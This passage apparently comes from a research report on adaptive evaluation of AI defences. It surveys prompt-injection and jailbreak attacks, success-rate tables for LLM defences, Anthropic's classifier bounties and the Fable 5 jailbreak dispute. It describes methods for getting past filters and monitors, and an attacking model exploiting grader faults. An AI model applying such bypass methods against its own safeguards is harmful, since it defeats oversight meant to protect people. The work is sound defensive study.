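Fraud fell in 2025 in the categories where imitation would seem most useful. Telephone-banking fraud fell by 53% to a record low of £7.9 million, which UK Finance attributes partly to software that recognises customers' voices and partly to fewer people banking by phone. Losses to criminals posing as the police or bank staff were the lowest since 2020, and cases of people opening card accounts in someone else's name fell by 13%. These falls are evidence against a large rise in AI impersonation in those categories by the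 end of 2025. They are weak evidence about investment scams, where losses rose by 40% and AI could help with fake advertisements and long conversations. Fraud under a wholly invented identity may not appear in the figures, because there is no real person to dispute the account and the lender may record the unpaid debt as an ordinary bad loan.

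## Testing defences with attacks designed against them

Banks, email providers and antivirus companies mostly learn how attackers will respond to a defence after releasing it. In an adaptive evaluation, evaluators try to find out beforehand, using attacks designed against the finished defence. Since 2017, researchers have tested defences for image classifiers, Go programs and language models this way, and have broken most of them.

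### How testers run an adaptive evaluation

Testers begin with the threat model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can see the model's internal workings, those who can see only the scores it gives to possible outputs, and those who can see only its final output. Testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century.

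The testers then look for the assumptions the defence relies on. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an AI agent twice and compares the runs. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, attackers achieved 76% of their goals without knowing about the second run and 95% when they knew about it.

The next step is to choose an objective, the score that the search for attacks will try to improve. It has to cover every part of the defence. If a detector screens a model's inputs, an attack that would persuade the model but sets off the detector is a failure. Testers might therefore minimise

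L(x) = L_model(x) + λ × L_detector(x),

where x is the attack. The first term is low when the model does what the attacker wants, the second is low when the detector passes the input, and λ sets their relative weight. A graded score helps, because a plain yes or no doesn't tell the search whether it is getting closer.

An attack can get past a detector even when it isn't designed to. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), researchers tested their own detector with an attack that targeted only the model's refusals. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests to one model, and the detector flagged none of them. The researchers therefore claim only that the detector finds unsafe inputs from senders who aren't adapting. If the attack had failed, they could not have told whether the detector was strong or the attack's objective was too narrow.

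The search itself is a loop. Testers propose some attacks, score them, keep the best and use those to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- gradient methods, which calculate which changes to the text should help
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the scores of its own attempts
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best attacks so far
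- human red teaming

The budget should be large enough that further attempts would add little.

Finally, testers check apparent successes by hand, because a search for attacks will exploit faults in the scoring as well as in the defence. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. A confirmed success proves that the defence can fail, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it is secure, because the testers may have searched badly.

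### Image defences, 2017 to 2020

Much of this method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) got past ten published detection methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven of them relied on making the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, which stopped standard attacks but left the classifier's weaknesses in place. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

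Developers began running their own adaptive tests, but these were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that those thirteen had already undergone adaptive evaluation.

These counts don't measure what share of all defences would fail, because researchers choose their targets and a broken defence makes a better paper. The 2018 study comes closest to measuring that share, since it covered every defence of a particular kind at the conference. One approach that held up was to train a classifier on new attacks that a search generates during training. Nasr and colleagues accept that this gives real protection, but only against the kinds of attack that the training includes.

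### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within stated limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that works for large image classifiers. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, then no change to the image smaller than

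R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64. The system estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty. Within the distance R it covers every attack, including ones that nobody has thought of.

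However, the distances are small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. A typical input has about 150,000 pixel values, each on a scale of 0 to 1, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A sticker on a road sign changes the image by far more than 0.5. Adding more noise can extend the distance but makes the classifier less accurate.

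This kind of certificate is even harder to apply to language. Someone can change almost every word of a harmful request without changing its meaning, so a guarantee that covers only small changes would miss most of what attackers do.

### Newly trained attackers in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. A robust system should be easier to build in Go, because attackers can make only legal moves and the best programs play far better than any human.

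In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this attack by training new attackers against each one. The attackers could query the defended program without limit but had no access to its weights.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The defended version never lost to the original attacker. After further training against this version, the attacker won 92% of games. That training took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. A new attacker found a different kind of weakness and won 91% of games.

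The second defence was a simulated arms race. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained a separate attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, and it won 81% of its games against that program.

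That figure depended on how much KataGo looked ahead. With eight times as much search per move, it lost 4% of games to the separate attacker. The defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them, since the last attacker from the arms race still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 16 times that amount.

For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. A newly adapted attacker won 78% of games against the new program.

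Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. The first two defences would therefore have looked almost completely successful in a static test. Most of the new attacks were variants of the original, and people could see how to defend against them, but the programs did not generalise from the variants they had already encountered.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise on 12 defences for language models. Three defences add or rearrange instructions in the prompt, three train the model to resist known attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to work.

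Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on attacks. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, another trained defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks also got past Data Sentinel, one of the two hidden-test defences, in every trial.

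The researchers tested the other seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that may contain prompt injections. The table shows the share of attack goals reached with two of the models they used. The static attack is a standard attack from the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search, with up to 800 attempts per goal.

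| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

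With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. PIGuard, a filter, resisted attacks best with Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

As a group, people did better than the search. More than 500 took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

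Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. Success rates per submission are a poor guide to how well a defence works, because they depend on who takes part and how hard they try. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, a difference probably due more to the contestants than to the filter.

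In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack for the AgentDojo benchmark hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers then designed new attacks against this model, and the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. They had developed it on a different set of user tasks, so it was not tailored to the ones in the test.

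The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger competition, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 60,000, or about one in 30, succeeded. Even so, within 100 attempts nearly all the agents had broken most of the rules tested.

### How large the gap was in 2026

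*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defence, it compared the most successful of five static attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. Averaged over the seven defences, the static attacks succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the adaptive ones in 41.8%. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points instead of 20.1.

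| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Worst static attack | Worst adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |

Some of the gap between the static and adaptive results probably comes from harder cases or generally stronger attacks, rather than from adaptation to the defence. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The success rate against the undefended model was also 11 points higher with the adaptive attacks.

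But all the defences faced the same 40 cases, so comparisons within the last column are fairer. PIGuard did far better than Prompt Sandwiching in the static test but worse in the adaptive one. Someone who chose PIGuard based on the static results would have got little more protection than with no defence.

He and colleagues also built their own defence, RETA, which trains a model against a varied set of generated attacks. No adaptive attack succeeded against it in more than 7.5% of cases. This is promising, but the history of image defences is a reason to withhold judgement until outsiders have attacked it.

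Adaptive attackers have an advantage partly because they can try again. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) gave an attacking model ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. On one small model, the success rate against their strongest defence rose from 9.7% of requests in a static test to 45.0%. When they hid the replies from the attacker on a sample of 100 requests, it still succeeded on 41, so most of the rise came from retrying rather than learning from the replies.

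Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, found the opposite with stronger models. Their benchmark, presented at ICML, has 21 scenarios in which one model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded in none of the contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and in 1% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and still rising. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker with as many attempts but no access to that history won none.

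The two results may differ because the attacks targeted different models. If a fair share of first attempts work against a small model, an attacker who keeps trying at random will eventually succeed. When almost no first attempt works, the attacker has to learn from the failures. If this explains the difference, static tests will become less informative as models improve.

### Results that change between versions

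The result of an adaptive attack applies only to the model version tested. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests in automated attacks on three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking model tries several wordings of a request, reads the replies and develops the most promising wordings. In persuasion, it rewords the request once and gets no feedback. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded, first among all requests and then among only those that the tested model answered at all.

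| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Tree search, answered only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below Opus 4.8's level. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of all attempts, which explains much of its lead under tree search. Its lead under persuasion remains when those attempts are excluded.

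The persuasion attack doesn't adapt to the model's replies, so a static test with well-written persuasive requests could have revealed most of the decline. Franco's static attacks on the two older models, which used codes, templates and role-play, succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts, so a developer who relied on them would have seen almost no risk in either model. The variety of attacks in a test can therefore matter as much as whether they adapt.

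The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1. But a stronger attacker is unlikely to explain everything, since the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests nearly halved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5 ranks best regardless of how many judges have to agree, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on that number. None of the tests included the extra filters and monitoring that a developer may run around a public model.

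Developers now publish results from their own adaptive tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, against which prompt injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. These figures are much more useful than a single static rate. But the developer chooses the attackers and the scenarios, so a lower figure for the next model means little unless the attackers are at least as strong and the scenarios at least as hard.

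### Defences outside the model

Most of the defences so far depend on a model or filter recognising malicious text. Some newer ones instead use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, whatever it has read. CaMeL, for example, works out the permitted steps from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted material. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

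Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their study because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for such defences comes mainly from static benchmarks, as it did for the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Using a small open model, Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent, in 4.2% with it, and in 2.6% when they rewrote the attack to target Progent.

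An adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is probably a weak attack, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. Progent also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. Better evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested ten defences with an automated search. On GPT-4o mini, five of the defences had stopped nearly all static attacks, and the search weakened all five except Progent.

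Implementation details matter, though. *INFUSE* (2026) reports no measurable security benefit from Progent or a simplified version of CaMeL, but it adapted both to a different kind of agent and limits its conclusion to those adaptations.

A proof also covers only the specific property it proves. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proven limit on which actions an agent may take with an unproven defence against misleading text. Under adaptive attack, no attempt to authorise a forbidden action succeeded, but the share of text attacks stopped fell from 94% to 87%. An agent with such a defence might never send money to a thief but could still give its user a false summary of a document. Some tasks, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, require an agent to act on untrusted material, and a strict limit on actions would block those too.

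### Do these tests assume too much of attackers?

Adaptive tests often give attackers more knowledge and computing power than real attackers have. Some let attackers use gradients, for instance, which real attackers seem to do without. Nasr and colleagues assume large resources because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes attackers. They don't consider a defence secure if an attacker can defeat it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors.

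In practice their attacks needed far less. In the AgentDojo tests where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. The contestants, who used only a web page, did at least as well as the automated attacks. Other people can also learn an attack once it has been found. The original Go attack took a lot of computing power to find, but a Go expert among the researchers learned to play it by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

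The search had one unrealistic advantage over filters, access to their confidence in each decision. Ma and colleagues removed this advantage. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is in use, makes few attempts and sees only whether an injection worked. PIGuard had blocked every static attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded despite these limits. Nasr and colleagues had reached success rates of 49% to 71% against PIGuard on other models. The attacker's limited knowledge may explain part of the difference.

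The objection is stronger when someone treats an adaptive result as a forecast. A 95% success rate in such a test means that a capable and persistent attacker can reach almost any goal on the list. Real attacks may succeed less often, since many real attackers are unskilled, give up early or lose their accounts.

### What an adaptive result predicts

An adaptive test is much better than a static one at predicting whether determined attackers will get past a defence, but it is less dependable for ranking defences. Nasr and colleagues found PIGuard more resistant than Prompt Sandwiching on all four models they used, while He and colleagues found the reverse on Qwen3-4B. The two studies used different models, cases and budgets, so a developer choosing between defences would need to test them on the system they will protect.

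Results don't carry over well from one model to another either. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. A library of last year's successful attacks is therefore a weak test of a new model, even if every attack in it was adaptive when it was made.

An overall rate can also hide serious weaknesses. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker tried to extract a secret and succeeded in 38 of 60 contests against Opus 4.6 and 12 of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another, the attacker pretended to have authority and succeeded in none of 60 contests against Opus and 47 of 60 against Gemini. Which model is safer depends on which of these attacks real attackers would want to make.

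Every result of an adaptive test is limited by the attackers who took part. Language models used as attackers sometimes refuse to write attacks, human attackers run out of time, and better attacking models keep appearing after the test ends. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as the test result, if the test matches the deployed system.

Test conditions often differ from those in deployment, and the difference can favour either the attacker or the defender. Jain and colleagues normally gave the attacker a fresh session for every attempt, so the defending model couldn't remember earlier ones. In a separate test on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests with fresh sessions and in 31% when the model could remember earlier attempts. Real attackers can usually open a new session, so a company would benefit from that memory only if it could recognise a returning attacker.

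## AI safeguards before and after public release

Anthropic has published detailed records of attacks on its own safeguards, including how many hours the attackers spent and what they found. In two cases, it later opened the same safeguards, or closely related ones, to the public. Those cases allow a rough comparison between the test results and what happened afterward.

### A prototype and a public challenge

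Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, and about 183 participated actively.

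Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten harmful questions. An automated grader passed each answer that scored at least half as well for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which passed on all ten questions.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unfit for release. The same paper describes an improved version, trained to block chemical-weapons requests, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. This version cut the success rate of a fixed set of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the bounty's participants had not attacked it.

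In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week. The questions were about chemical weapons, so the guarded version was presumably a form of the improved system. The table compares the two tests, and its figures for the public test come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Bug bounty on the prototype | Public challenge |
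|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Definition of success | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to all ten | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to all eight |
| Feedback on answers | One retry after a graded submission | Automated grader available throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

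The challenge system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, which helped run the challenge.

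By the central estimates, participants spent more hours on the test that produced no universal jailbreak than on the one that did, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference. The challenge had fewer questions and quicker feedback, and its safeguards probably refused far less. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader and could check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week-long challenge. It could have updated them in a real product, but a real product has to withstand attack for much longer.

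Universal jailbreaks were hard to find, as the bounty had suggested. Even in the easier challenge, finding one took thousands of hours. But the bounty didn't test a system that people would be willing to use, so it couldn't show that such a system would resist jailbreaks.

The bounty also exposed a fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to how Anthropic had set up the system, which let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer.

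### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty asked for a universal jailbreak. Willison thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues made this choice because they were most concerned about novices, who would need correct and detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions across all their reports. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, independently of the others, the chance of getting one at every step would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

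Sharma and colleagues say that calculation is illustrative, and it fits novices best. Someone with scientific training may need help with only two steps, which gives 0.6^2, or 36%. Attackers can also look up a missing step elsewhere. Willison's objection is stronger in cybersecurity, where one answer may be enough to do damage.

The result also depends on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Nine of the 113 reports passed on at least seven of the ten questions. FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters would require eight, so some of the nine might have counted as universal by that standard. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and thought many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

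### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on red teaming of four later systems, this time with eight questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it succeeded on at least six.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
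| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, cheaper to run | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The system in the first row has the same basic design as the 2025 prototype, but it refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it isn't comparable with the thousands of hours spent on the prototype. The questions and rewards may have differed too. Still, participants in the earlier bounty found no universal jailbreaks, which suggests that much of the prototype's strength came from refusing so much.

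The production system's lower rate of high-risk jailbreaks could easily be due to chance. At the two-stage version's rate, participants would have found an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and they found one.

Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is better evidence than the 2025 comparison for the claim that a long test can miss what other attackers will find, because both groups attacked the same system.

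Automated attacks have since become stronger. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers. It also succeeded against the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5, so the problem of tests missing later attacks isn't confined to Anthropic. Safeguards of this type had survived thousands of hours of human red teaming. However, a success against one version of Constitutional Classifiers doesn't show that the others would fail.

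### What testers found before the release of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said the company was releasing the model now largely because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

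Anthropic announced that a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, as ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports. Most of those hours were spent attacking a different model, because the public part of the bounty used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and only a much smaller private part used Fable 5 itself, according to the Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows the main tests of the cybersecurity safeguards.

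| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, later some steps of longer tasks |
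| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | Exploited a browser vulnerability and did some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, so the new classifiers made a large difference. Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a major weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

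The bounty gives weaker evidence about Fable 5. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, and Anthropic says both limits reduce its confidence in the results. If each private submission took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, the 2,000 submissions amount to about 20 hours of attacks on Fable 5 itself.

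Two of the tests show how much a static test can miss. The unnamed partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on the launch safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. AISI's red teamers developed their own jailbreak for the same safeguards and within hours were using it to get answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' relative strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

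Anthropic also forecast how robust its classifiers would be, which few developers do. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it didn't expect them to be perfectly robust.

### Release, suspension and return

Soon after the release, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information. In its view, Pliny had overcome the model's own tendency to refuse, a familiar weakness of language models, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms.

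A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had much greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon alerted the US government on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Friday, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

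The two sides disagree about what happened in between. The White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. Anthropic said in a public statement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

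Officials considered the model more capable than any other on the market and saw it as a threat to national security. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated case. Nolan also mentions a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for that is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it.

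Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions defenders ask, and that AI models need to be able to help with those. In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, the bug-bounty programme 0DIN claimed to have had eleven jailbreaks on file before Amazon's became public, and expected more when Fable 5 returned. 0DIN's business is collecting jailbreaks, so it benefits if they seem numerous, and its count doesn't show how serious they were.

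The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore considers the bypass minor. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

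### Was the Amazon bypass a failure?

Whether a safeguard has failed depends on whether failure means letting through anything it was meant to block, or only something that helps an attacker. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are for. They are meant to block the writing of code that exploits vulnerabilities, but not all searches for vulnerabilities, because defenders need to find them too. Anthropic considers vulnerabilities that other models can find low-risk, although the classifiers block many requests to find them as a safety margin.

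By that list, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk, but the demonstration code seems to belong to a category that the classifiers should have blocked. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, an attacker gained nothing by getting it from Fable 5. The safeguard may therefore have failed without giving attackers any uplift, and Anthropic's proposed severity scale gives its lowest rating to jailbreaks that provide no uplift.

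Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. It doesn't show what the same technique might have got out of Fable 5 on harder problems, where the model is far ahead of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and Moussouris's reading of the report supports that. A government could still want proof that the technique would also fail on harder problems before letting the model back, though that is a much stricter standard than the pre-release tests were meant to meet. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring safeguards that nobody can ever bypass would keep every such model off the market.

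### How well the tests of Fable 5 predicted events

On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is consistent with the bounty results but only weakly confirms them, because the public had used the launch version for only about three days, from 9 to 12 June. The model returned on 1 July with a different classifier, so later experience can't properly test the original prediction.

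AISI's partial result was closer to what happened. Its red teamers had needed only hours to get answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Amazon's researchers reported a bypass in the same area two days after the release. A reader of the system card could have expected narrow bypasses like this to appear quickly. Whether Anthropic's own forecast came true again depends on the definition, since the classifiers withstood several days of attack if only universal jailbreaks count, but not if any bypass does.

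The bounty was poorly suited to predicting this dispute. Participants had to get the model through a whole task, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Requests near the boundary between defence and attack received less attention, and most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was of this kind. Anthropic said that US officials had taken part in red teaming before the launch (Quartz, 2026), and a source close to the company told Axios that the government had known the release date and had not objected.

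The new classifier's figure of over 99% comes from testing one known technique. Like a static test result, it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against someone who changes the technique. Anthropic also has not quantified the extra false positives.

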